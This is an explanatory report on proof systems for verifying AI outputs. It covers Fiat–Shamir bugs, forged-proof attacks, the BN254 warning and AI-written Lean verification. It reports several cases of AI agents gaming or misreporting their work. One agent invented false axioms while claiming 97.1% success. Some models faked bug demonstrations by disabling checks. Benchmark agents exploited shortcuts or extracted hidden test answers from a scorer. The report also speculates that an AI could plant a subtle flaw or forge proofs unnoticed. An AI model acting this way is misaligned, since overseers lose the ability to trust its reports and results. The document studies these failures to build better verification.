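| Sampled traces | Milliseconds per pass and a few megabytes per proof | A cheat changes many intermediate values | Good detection of swapped models, weak against a single changed value |
| Attested hardware | Usually under 7% | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the key | A signed statement of which program the chip loaded |
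| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of the answer | The cryptography is secure and the proof software is correct | Every step of the integer model, with a negligible chance of error |

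## How have proof systems accepted false statements?

The tiny error rates of systems like FlashProve hold only if the cryptography is secure and the software is correct. Researchers have exploited coding mistakes to make real verifiers accept false statements, and they have found a weakness in a standard protocol that remains even when the code is correct. Some mathematical assumptions behind deployed systems have also failed or been seriously questioned.

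### Values missing from the hash

*Unfaithful Claims* (2026), a report by the security company OtterSec, describes the same mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each one, a prover could get the verifier to accept an impossible result. To demonstrate this, OtterSec set up public puzzles in which players use the old flaws in Jolt and Nexus to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s.

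The mistake was in the Fiat–Shamir transform, where the hash has to cover every value that affects a later check. If the hash omits one, the prover can see the "random" number before choosing that value.

Suppose a program's correct results are 12 and 30, and the verifier checks both at once using a random weight of 7. It computes 12 + 7 × 30 = 222 and compares this with a number that the rest of the proof establishes. If the hash that produces the weight covers the results, changing either result also changes the weight, so a false pair will almost certainly fail. If the hash leaves them out, the weight stays at 7 whatever the prover claims. The prover can then report 19 and 29, which pass because 19 + 7 × 29 is also 222.

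| System | What the hash left out | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | The sums that sum-check was supposed to verify | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total in the lookup argument | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output and final state | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | The program's public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | The public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
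| Ceno | Totals for the memory and lookup records | 5 March 2026 |

The real equations have more unknowns than the example, but they are still solvable. Most are linear, and the ones in Ceno reduce to a quadratic. The prover doesn't have to break the hash function, so a longer hash would not have helped.

Each fix took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why six teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol, in which the prover must commit before the verifier replies, and they often don't list what the hash must cover. The software is also modular, so the programmers of one layer may assume that another layer has hashed a value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless.

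Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this kind of bug, because a verifier that accepts false proofs works normally until someone attacks it. Testing with randomly altered proofs rarely helps either, because the false values have to satisfy exact equations. To prevent such bugs, some developers use software that automatically adds every message from the prover to the hash. Binius64 largely followed this approach, but its public inputs reached the verifier separately and never entered the hash.

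### Other mistakes in the software

Recursion, in which a circuit verifies another proof, creates another place for errors. If the circuit's copy of the verifier leaves out a check, a prover can turn an invalid proof into one that verifiers accept. SP1, a widely used zkVM, had a flaw in its recursion (CVE-2026-40323).

A verifier with correct code can also accept false statements if it is misconfigured. The cryptocurrency project FoomCash lost money this way. In a system with a trusted setup, for example, the verifier relies on a key that the setup produces, and a badly made key can let anyone forge proofs.

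A zkVM can work perfectly and still certify a false claim if the program it runs has a bug. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the program Google used to support its estimate of how easily a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography. The program simulated a secret quantum circuit on 9,024 inputs to test whether it added points on a curve correctly. It also counted the circuit's operations and qubits and checked that they stayed below stated limits. Readers can't see the circuit, so they depend on the program to count correctly. If it counted too few operations, a circuit that exceeded the limit could pass, and the proof would still be valid.

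People often discover a forged proof on a blockchain because money disappears. A forged proof of an experiment or a benchmark score might never cause a visible loss, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, readers can't inspect the data that would expose the forgery.

### A program that predicts its own test

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov described an attack that works even if the code is correct. It targets a standard argument that combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's secret input and the Fiat–Shamir transform. For every choice of hash function, they could build a program about which the verifier would accept a false statement. Theorists already knew that the transform could make some protocols unsound, but they had designed those protocols to fail, while this one was in practical use.

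The attack works because a hash is an ordinary computation, so the program that the prover is proving can perform it too. GKR begins by comparing the claimed output with the real output at a "random" point *r*, which comes from a hash. Suppose the output consists of two numbers. The dishonest program works out *r* in advance and outputs *r* and *r* − 1. The polynomial that encodes these numbers is

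*r* − X,

because it equals *r* at X = 0 and *r* − 1 at X = 1. The prover then claims that the program output two zeros, which is false for every *r*. The polynomial for two zeros is zero everywhere, and *r* − X is zero at X = *r*. The two polynomials therefore agree at the one point that the verifier examines, and the prover can do the rest of the proof honestly.

A live verifier would defeat this trick by choosing *r* after the prover had committed to the program and its input. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the program would have almost no chance of guessing *r*.

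A prover can use the attack only on a program that contains the trick. If an independent evaluator writes the scoring program, the developer can't insert the trick. But in AI research, the agent that runs an experiment usually writes the code too. If that agent also produced the proof, it could write a program for which the proof system would accept a false result.

Khovratovich and his colleagues showed that for any program and any desired output, they could build a second program that always behaves exactly like the first, yet the proof system accepts a proof that it produced the desired output. Testing cannot distinguish the two programs, even on every possible input, so a reviewer has to read the code or insist on a version that somebody else wrote.

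One defence is to use a hash function too complex for the program to compute. This is difficult to combine with recursion, where the circuit has to contain the verifier and therefore the hash function. The attack applies to one family of arguments, and doesn't show that STARKs or zkVMs in general have the same weakness.

### Security levels that rested on a conjecture

Many hash-based systems based their security levels on a mathematical conjecture that turned out to be false. To save work, these systems combine many lists of values using random weights and run FRI or a similar test only on the result. This is safe if a list far from every low-degree polynomial almost never becomes close to one when the prover combines it with others.

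Theorems about **proximity gaps** guarantee this up to a certain distance. Designers often assumed the guarantee extended almost to the greatest possible distance, which let them use fewer random checks. In November 2025, researchers disproved the conjectures behind that assumption.

The effect is easiest to see for a trace with a million rows that the prover writes out at eight million points. The proven guarantee covers lists that differ from every suitable polynomial at up to about 65% of the points. The conjectured guarantee went up to 87.5%. If a list differs at 87.5% of the points, a random check misses the problem 12.5% of the time, and each check adds three bits of security:

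| Basis for the security level | Chance that one check misses | Security from 34 checks | Checks needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproved conjecture | 12.5% | 102 bits | 34 |
| Proven theorem | About 35% | 51 bits | 67 |

In this example, the system could have lost at most 51 bits of security. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because the known counterexamples are close to the conjectured limit and don't show that security falls all the way to the proven level. A deployed system's loss depends on how close to the limit its designers set its parameters.

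Designers who want to rely only on the theorem can add more checks. Going from 34 checks to 67 would nearly double the largest part of the proof, since each check takes up almost nine kilobytes. Proofs already published keep their lower level of security.

### The warning about BN254

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many pairing-based SNARKs use, "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (CoinLab, *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). Drake said attacks were within reach of well-resourced adversaries.

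The researchers urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Its four pools held about $444 million, and Drake noted that a single forged proof could drain them. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can't wait for a repair. The warning also covered other privacy services, as well as applications on several blockchains that accept BN254 proofs.

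Cryptographers already knew that the curve, BN254, was weaker than intended. According to CFRG's *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (2026), a draft from a group that develops cryptographic standards for the internet, many software libraries adopted BN254 as a 128-bit curve, but it provides no more than 100 bits of security. The weakness comes from the pairing, which lets an attacker move the problem from the curve to a finite field, where better attacks exist.

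A security level of 100 bits would not by itself make an attack feasible, because a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Drake's statement therefore implies a much faster attack than the one the 100-bit figure is based on. But CoinLab found no description of an actual attack on BN254 and called the announcement a risk warning.

Experts also gave different advice about other elliptic curves. The foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Those wallets also use an elliptic curve, but one without a practical pairing. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had given broader advice a few days earlier, after a briefing on recent discoveries. He told people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another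 common form of encryption, was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Some systems for proving machine learning use BN254. The ezkl toolkit, which South and colleagues used for their evaluation scores, makes KZG commitments on this curve. zkLLM uses BLS12-381, and FlashProve commits to weights with Merkle trees, so the warning doesn't directly affect either. But developers often use Groth16 on BN254 to shrink a large hash-based proof, because Ethereum has built-in operations for that curve. A reader who receives only the small proof then depends on BN254, even though the original proof did not.

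An attacker who can solve the discrete logarithm problem on the elliptic curve used for KZG commitments can recover the trusted setup's secret number and forge proofs with it. A company that had committed to its model's weights with KZG could then pass off another model's answers as coming from the committed one. Old proofs would still be good evidence, but only if readers could show that they existed before anyone could carry out the attack.

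Groth16's zero-knowledge property doesn't depend on the curve being hard to break, so an attacker who broke the curve could forge new proofs but couldn't extract the hidden data from old ones.

### When the prover knows more cryptography than the verifier

AI systems are now finding weaknesses of this kind. The day before the BN254 warning, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately discovered flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so software fixes won't remove them. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

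The companies named no algorithm and didn't publish their methods, so their statement doesn't confirm that AI has broken BN254 or any other part of a SNARK. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, describes the speculation about the missing details. The US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, while British officials said there was no immediate threat. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

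Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented interactive proofs, argued that week that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point, and both say they are adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Another AI result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, does not by itself give a practical attack on hash functions. The hypothesis said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a hash collision can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the refutation describes how running time grows as problems become very large, while a hash has a fixed length. Cryptographers also never derived the security of functions like SHA-256 from the hypothesis.

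Still, a SNARK is sound only against provers that can't break its cryptography, and outsiders may not know what an AI company's best model can break. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government, but few other people knew about them at first. During such a period, a dishonest company, or an AI system acting without its company's knowledge, could forge proofs in a system that outside experts still considered secure.

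The danger depends on how much cryptography the proof system uses. Assuming that the software is correct, these are the main ways to cheat:

| Type of check | What a dishonest prover has to do |
|---|---|
| GKR with a live verifier that reads the whole input | Guess the verifier's random numbers |
| GKR or FRI with a live verifier and Merkle commitments | Guess the random numbers or find a hash collision |
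| A hash-based SNARK | Find a collision, search for favourable hashes, or exploit a weakness in the transform |
| Groth16 or KZG | Solve the problem behind the elliptic curve or recover the setup's secret |

GKR is safe even against an AI system with unlimited computing power if a live verifier reads the whole input, but that verifier has to see the model's weights. With Merkle commitments, an auditor could run a live check without seeing the weights. The live check would stop the prover from privately trying millions of hashes, but the auditor would still depend on the hash function's security, and readers would have to trust the auditor.

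Readers who need a proof that anyone can check could ask for two separate proofs of the same statement, one using hashes and the other using elliptic curves. A dishonest prover would then have to break both systems. Wrapping one proof inside the other doesn't give this protection, because breaking either system would be enough to get a false statement accepted.

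## Who checks a proof system that AI wrote?

AI produced most of FlashProve, and its makers can't have read all of it line by line. According to 杨, Claude did much of the work on the protocol paper, the code, the tests and the code review. The paper is 114 pages long, and formal proofs make up 95.2% of the public repository. These proofs take up nearly 400 MB, or about ten million lines at 40 characters a line. Anthropic lists eight human authors, including Alessandro Chiesa, who also worked on the security bounds for Kilian's protocol. The team had a computer check the proofs, so people only have to check what the proofs are about, which is a smaller job.

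### What the computer checks

The team used the proof-checking program Lean, where every theorem has a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Authors can also leave things unproved, either by declaring an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, or by writing "sorry" where a proof should go. Readers can have Lean list the axioms and gaps behind any theorem.

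FlashProve's theorems cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, according to Pogorelec. The repository has two verifiers. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, but a Lean proof shows that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is fast enough for everyday use. The evidence for the C++ verifier is that it agreed with the Lean one on every test proof.

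That comparison catches some mistakes much better than others. Suppose the C++ verifier left a value out of its hash, as in the six systems that OtterSec examined, but the Lean verifier included it. The two would compute different "random" numbers, and an honest proof would almost certainly fail one of them. But if the C++ verifier skipped a check, both would still accept every honest proof, and only a proof forged to exploit the missing check would reveal the difference. For an important claim, a reader can run the slower Lean verifier instead.

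Anthropic also says it doesn't guarantee that the three versions of the protocol (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) all agree. Someone has to review the Lean statements by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help.

No part of the prover has been formally verified. This doesn't threaten soundness, which has to hold against any prover, but it could expose model weights that a company wants to keep secret. A faulty prover that reused random numbers could leak information about the weights while still producing valid proofs.

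### What the SP1 theorems left out

In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified "the entire core" of its zkVM, SP1 Hypercube, in Lean. The claim covered 62 machine instructions. Each theorem establishes that if one row of the execution trace satisfies SP1's equations, the instruction has the effect the official RISC-V specification requires.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), an article for the Ethereum Foundation, describes a bug in JALR, one of those 62 instructions. JALR tells the processor to jump to another place in the program. It adds two numbers to get the address and then sets the last binary digit to zero, so 1,000 + 1 should give 1,000. SP1 skipped the second step and got 1,001. Its equations required the address to be a multiple of 4, so the prover crashed. The official RISC-V test suite exposed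 the bug. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, and the other failure was on an instruction that SP1 had never implemented.

The verification missed this bug for two reasons. It covered only soundness, and the bug was a failure of completeness, meaning that SP1 couldn't prove a correct run of a valid program. The JALR theorem also assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4 before any digit changed, so it didn't apply to the inputs that caused the crash. Succinct fixed the bug in the next release.

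Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare them with the RISC-V specification, and the agent found worse problems. Because of a copying error, the theorem for one instruction assumed that the same cell of the trace contained both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepted the proof, but the theorem established nothing. Other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte.

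| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct theorems | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and similar | 10 | 7 | JALR excluded valid inputs, and two had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them for the wrong specification, and one instruction had no theorem |

That leaves 51 of the 62. The instruction with the contradictory assumptions worked correctly, and its theorem was easy to repair. But even 62 correct theorems would have covered only single steps. The announcement listed the parts that join the steps, such as the consistency of memory, as unverified assumptions.

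### AI finds proofs more easily than it writes statements

Succinct later used Claude to verify VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. VEIL's security depends on about 30 pages of mathematics that hadn't been peer reviewed. Dalal, who also co-wrote FlashProve, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the work took people one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper, when ten times is common. The verification found that one protocol hid its data slightly less perfectly than the paper claimed, an error that doesn't matter in practice.

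Claude wrote the proofs largely by itself. People spent most of their time on the definitions and theorem statements, which needed dozens of revisions. For example, Claude often put "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. "Every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "one key opens every lock", but the two can look almost the same in Lean. Claude also defined dishonest provers without some of the information a real one would have by that round. A protocol that is secure against these weaker provers can still be insecure against real ones, and the kernel would accept a proof of the weaker result. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the AI.

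Dalal never caught Claude taking shortcuts such as inventing axioms, but *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that did. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions it had to prove for a cryptographic library. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had made up, and ten of these were false for some inputs. A complete proof without invented axioms can still miss a bug if the specification is too weak. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a report on security software written by AI agents, describes failures that include a "transposed" key derivation that passed every proof requirement.

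*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) addresses the gap between Lean and running code. Software tools translate Rust code into Lean, people state what the code should do, and people or AI systems supply the proofs. The team applied this method to eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero that are parts of working zkVMs.

For FRI's folding step, the team proved that the translated code computes exactly the value in the mathematical definition and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows. But the tools couldn't translate the production version, so the team proved this about a simplified rewrite, and readers have to trust that the two are equivalent.

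An AI prover called Aleph completed two of the six theorems about another part of FRI, and the other four were still unfinished in the public repository. Klaus and her colleagues found that AI handled routine logic well, but people still had to choose the specifications and work out which facts stay true throughout a loop. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

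### AI as the auditor

AI can also search for the errors that remain. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes how the company's AI auditor, zkao, found a critical bug in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. Programs use the library to check pairings, the last step in verifying a Groth16 or KZG proof.

The library first combines the inputs into a number *f*. The claim is true if *f* raised to a certain enormous power equals 1, but computing that power inside a zkVM is slow. The prover instead supplies two numbers, *c* and *u*, and the program checks that

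*f* · *u* = *c*^λ,

where λ is a fixed exponent. This shortcut works only if *u* belongs to a smaller set of numbers, and the program never checked that. A dishonest prover could choose *c* = 1 and *u* = 1/*f*, which turns the equation into 1 = 1 for any *f*. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, so it would have produced a valid proof that the program had accepted a forgery. The repair was to check that three components of *u* are zero.

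zkao needed more than nine and a half hours to find this. zkSecurity had already scanned OpenVM with two generations of ordinary AI models, which confidently rated several findings as critical or high, but none was exploitable. Asking a model to demonstrate its attack didn't settle the matter either, because models wrote convincing demonstrations of bugs that weren't real, sometimes by switching off the checks that would have stopped them. People confirmed the genuine bug, and OpenVM fixed it.

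An AI auditor's report that it found no bugs is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI reviewers on post-quantum cryptography hardware designs with known flaws. When asked simply to review a whole design, the reviewers noticed one set of missing checks in the signature verifier in three of six sessions, and another in only one. When the prompt hinted at the flawed parts, they found both in all six sessions.

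The study also planted one-line errors that passed the functional tests, and it told reviewers which part to examine. All 20 sessions found the errors in the verifier, but only 3 of 20 found those in another component. This may be because most of the verifier errors were next to a comment stating the rule they broke, though the study didn't test this. If each session has a one-in-six chance of finding a flaw, ten independent sessions will all miss it about 16% of the time, and repeated runs of one model probably aren't independent.

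Comparing two programs can give an auditor a clearer signal. *Chai* (2026) describes AI agents that search for inputs on which different cryptographic libraries disagree. The agents produced more than 100 findings across 47 libraries, including a critical flaw in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices. This method would suit FlashProve because it already has two verifiers. Agents could look for a forged proof that the C++ verifier accepts and the Lean verifier rejects.

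### What one accepted proof depends on

Suppose a customer receives a FlashProve proof and the C++ verifier accepts it. The **trusted base** is everything that has to be right for that to mean what the customer thinks it means:

| Part | What could be wrong | Who or what made it |
|---|---|---|
| The link between the commitment and the model's name | The commitment belongs to a different model | The provider, perhaps with an outside auditor |
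| The integer version of the model | It behaves differently from the advertised one | Claude and the FlashProve team |
| The Lean definitions and theorem statements | They describe a weaker guarantee | Claude and the FlashProve team |
| Lean's kernel | A bug lets it accept a false proof | Lean's developers |
| BLAKE2, the hash function | Somebody finds a way to exploit it | Human cryptographers |
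| The C++ verifier | It omits a check that the Lean verifier makes | Claude and the FlashProve team |
| The compiler, operating system and processor | They run the verifier incorrectly | Software and chip makers |

The ten million lines of Lean proof aren't in the table because the kernel checks them, and the prover isn't there because soundness doesn't depend on it. A customer who uses the Lean verifier no longer has to trust the C++ code, but has to trust the software that runs Lean programs.

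Nobody knows how to prove that a hash function like BLAKE2 is secure. People trust it because years of attacks have failed, and AI is now attempting attacks too. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, reports that models found design flaws in several full-strength schemes. According to *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026), 21 cryptographers formed a group in late November to assess such advances and advise on how to disclose them.

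For a zkVM proof, the program and the compiler that translated it must also be right. A zkVM proves that the translated instructions ran, so if the compiler made a mistake, the proof is valid for the wrong program. For *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), researchers started with 124 candidate bugs in LLVM, which Rust's compiler uses to generate machine instructions. An AI agent tried to write Rust programs that triggered the bugs. The researchers kept a program only if it behaved differently when compiled with the faulty compiler than with the repaired one.

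### A small base that few people can read

The case for trusting AI-written proof systems is that people can concentrate their checking on a small part of them. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging app's main software library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions. They worked from the unmodified machine code, which avoids the gap between Lean and running code that remains in FlashProve. FlashProve's repository is public, so a rival company that wanted to embarrass Anthropic could search the statements there for mistakes.

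But far fewer people can read those statements than can read ordinary code. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check because it fits on one line and Lean's main mathematical library already contains it. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, and a program confirmed that its statement matched the library's. A soundness theorem, by contrast, needs definitions of the protocol, the dishonest prover and the hash function, and no standard version exists to compare them with. Dalal estimates that a full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

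Publishing the statements doesn't mean anyone will read them carefully. SP1's statements had been public for seven months when Gunton's article described their errors. Some of those errors were easy to catch. Asking for a single row that satisfied all the assumptions of the contradictory theorem would have exposed the contradiction at once, and an AI agent found it by working through a list.

A deliberate flaw would be harder to find. An AI that wanted to leave a flaw in a proof system could define the dishonest prover a little too weakly, as Claude did by accident in VEIL. For a system meant to check AI companies, it would be safer to have outside experts write the definitions and theorem statements. An AI could then write the verifier and all the proofs, because the kernel would reject any proof that didn't establish the experts' theorems.

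## Which claims in AI research are precise enough to prove?

A proof system can only prove claims that a program can check. Cryptographers write the program as a relation *R*(*x*, *w*), which takes a public statement *x* and the prover's data *w* and returns yes or no. An accepted proof shows that the prover knows some *w* for which the result is yes. For a benchmark score, *x* contains the commitments to the weights and questions, the scoring program and the claimed score, while *w* contains the weights. *R* runs the model, marks its answers and compares the result with the claimed score. Everyone has to agree on *R* before the prover makes the proof, or the prover could pick a scoring program that its model passes.

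A prover can prove a claim only if someone can write a program *R* that checks it. Nobody can write one for "the model is safe", so the prover has to prove a different claim, such as "the model refused these 500 requests", and leave readers to infer safety from it.

Claims about every possible input need a different approach. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so no program can try them all. Instead, *w* can be a mathematical proof, and *R* can be a proof checker such as Lean's kernel. Someone can use this approach to prove that a program sorts every list correctly. Proving claims about language models is harder, partly because few of the properties people care about have a formal definition.

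### One report, claim by claim

Suppose an AI agent reports that method M cut a model's deceptive answers from 21% to 9% on benchmark B, averaged over three seeds, and concludes that M makes models more honest. The report makes at least seven claims:

| Claim | Can the agent prove it? |
|---|---|
| Each committed model got its stated score from the stated scoring program | Yes, now |
| The scores average 21% without M and 9% with it | Yes, now |
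| The models came from the declared training recipes | In principle, at high cost |
| The answers counted as deceptive were deceptive | Only relative to a definition that others may dispute |
| The 21% models are a fair baseline | No |
| M makes models more honest outside the test | No |
| The result is important | No |

The scores are fairly cheap to prove. Suppose B has 1,000 questions, each model has 32 billion parameters and each answer is about 4,000 tokens long. With Sable, proving the answers of all six models (three seeds with M and three without) would take about 150 GPU-hours and cost about $380, not counting any model that marks the answers.

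Proving the training is much slower. At VeriLoRA's speed for its largest model, proving six fine-tuning runs of 1,000 steps each would take about eight weeks on one GPU.

An average also doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. If the three models trained with M scored 6%, 9% and 12%, the usual 95% confidence interval for the method's average runs from about 1.5% to 16.5%. A program can calculate that interval, so the agent could prove the calculation too. But the formula assumes that results from different seeds follow a bell curve, and nobody can confirm that from three scores.

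### Which answers are deceptive?

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) define deception as a model "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". To turn this definition into a program, someone has to decide how to tell what the model privately knows. One option is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure, and count the second answer as deceptive if it contradicts the first.

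This rule makes the claim precise enough to prove, but it would count a model that changed its answer because the second prompt contained a good argument. It would also miss a model that misled people using only true statements. If method M trained the model to do that, the measured rate would fall while users were misled as often as before.

Researchers don't agree on a definition of deception either. The definition in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, doesn't strictly require the AI to have a goal of producing false beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A proof can therefore establish that 9% of answers met B's definition, but readers have to judge how good that definition is.

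### A real report of this kind

Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in small open models. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the invented report, honest answers rose from 79% to 91%, so method M closed 0.12/0.21, or 57%, of the gap to 100%. The best real method for deception closed 82%, measured as a geometric mean over several benchmarks. Someone had to choose that kind of average, and it drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark.

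The study already had some of the safeguards that a proof system would need. Each agent had to describe its method before training and couldn't later revise the description to suit the results. The evaluator scored only code that an AI monitor had approved. A proof could remove the need to trust the evaluator, but the monitor is harder to replace. One of its rules banned benchmark data from the training set. A program can detect exact copies, but deciding when data resembles a benchmark too closely takes judgement. Ten of the 39 methods that the team flagged for cheating involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format.

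Whether a baseline is fair is also a matter of judgement, and proving all the scores correct would not have made the comparison with people fairer. The best agent methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues give these reasons for not treating it as a direct comparison.

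Chen and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other settings. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on larger models. Each test could have its own proof, and together the tests make the broader claim more believable, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations "only proxies" for how a model behaves in real use.

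### Other research outputs

Most kinds of research output contain a similar mixture:

| Output | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | The code passes these tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Algorithmic speed-up | The new program gives the same outputs in fewer operations | Whether the chosen inputs are typical |
| Mathematical proof | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement matches the intended theorem |
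| Ablation (removing one part of a system to see what it contributes) | The score falls from one figure to another without that part | Why it falls |
| Interpretability finding (a claim about how a network works inside) | Switching off a certain internal signal makes a certain output rarer | Whether the signal represents, say, an intention to deceive |
| Safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to use) | The individual test results and calculations | Whether the evidence is relevant and complete |
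| Research plan | The budget adds up | Whether the work is worth doing |

A zkVM can prove how many instructions a program executed, but not how long it took to run, because running time also depends on the machine. A program that performs half as many operations can be slower if it fetches data from memory more often. To check a claimed speed-up in seconds, readers need to repeat the measurement or trust the machine that made it.

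### Correct scores that miss the point

An agent can satisfy a specification exactly and still defeat its purpose. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. The agents could edit their own prediction program but not the program that scored it. The shortcut raised the score on a public test but was useless on a hidden one.

One task resembles predicting households' electricity use when the same households appear in both the training data and the public test. Each household's use varies in a way that can't be predicted from the other data. An agent can get an excellent score by looking up a household's past usage instead of learning what determines usage in general, but this stops working when the test includes new households.

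Agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of all runs, and in 82.5% of runs on the task with repeated sources. The public scores were still correct, so an agent could have attached a valid proof to any of them. Explicitly telling agents not to use such shortcuts reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. AI judges decided which runs counted as exploiting a shortcut, and a judge from a company that made none of the agents gave a similar figure, 59.5%. The agents used models that their makers have since replaced, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so current rates may differ.

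Agents at Anthropic found shortcuts that their designers hadn't planted. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. They scored the agents on how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers tuned by hand over a week.

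Some agents worked out the hidden test answers from the scoring service. An agent would submit a full set of predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Other agents, asked to classify programs as correct or incorrect, ran the programs. Each score was an accurate count of correct predictions, but predictions obtained in these ways are not evidence about learning from a weak teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new ones.

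The 0.97 came from a dataset the team chose because it was hard to cheat on, and the winning method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the team tried another of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The team suspects they didn't adapt the method well enough.

A specification can rule out a known shortcut by requiring good performance on a second, hidden test, but someone has to choose the right test. In the household example, the same trick would also pass a hidden test that used the same households. Wen and colleagues found that some shortcuts worked even on test data that they had deliberately chosen to differ from the training data.

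### Theorems that don't match the problem

Mathematics should be the easiest case, because its claims are precise and Lean checks the proofs. But someone still has to translate each claim into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On a closed interval, this means that an unbroken curve has a highest point.) One plausible translation omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true, much like the statement that for every point, some point is at least as high. That statement can be proved in one line, because every point is as high as itself, but it doesn't imply that a highest point exists.

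*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) looked for such errors in the published output of leading AI provers. It examined 635 proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover wrote for miniF2F, a widely used collection of competition mathematics problems. Lean accepted all of them, and none had gaps or invented axioms, though eleven relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. But an automatic comparison rated 15.2% of DeepSeek's statements in the test set as misaligned with the original problems. The comparison measures how similar two texts are, so it can be wrong about individual problems, but the overall rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that experts found in separate work. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the released proofs were only problem statements with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

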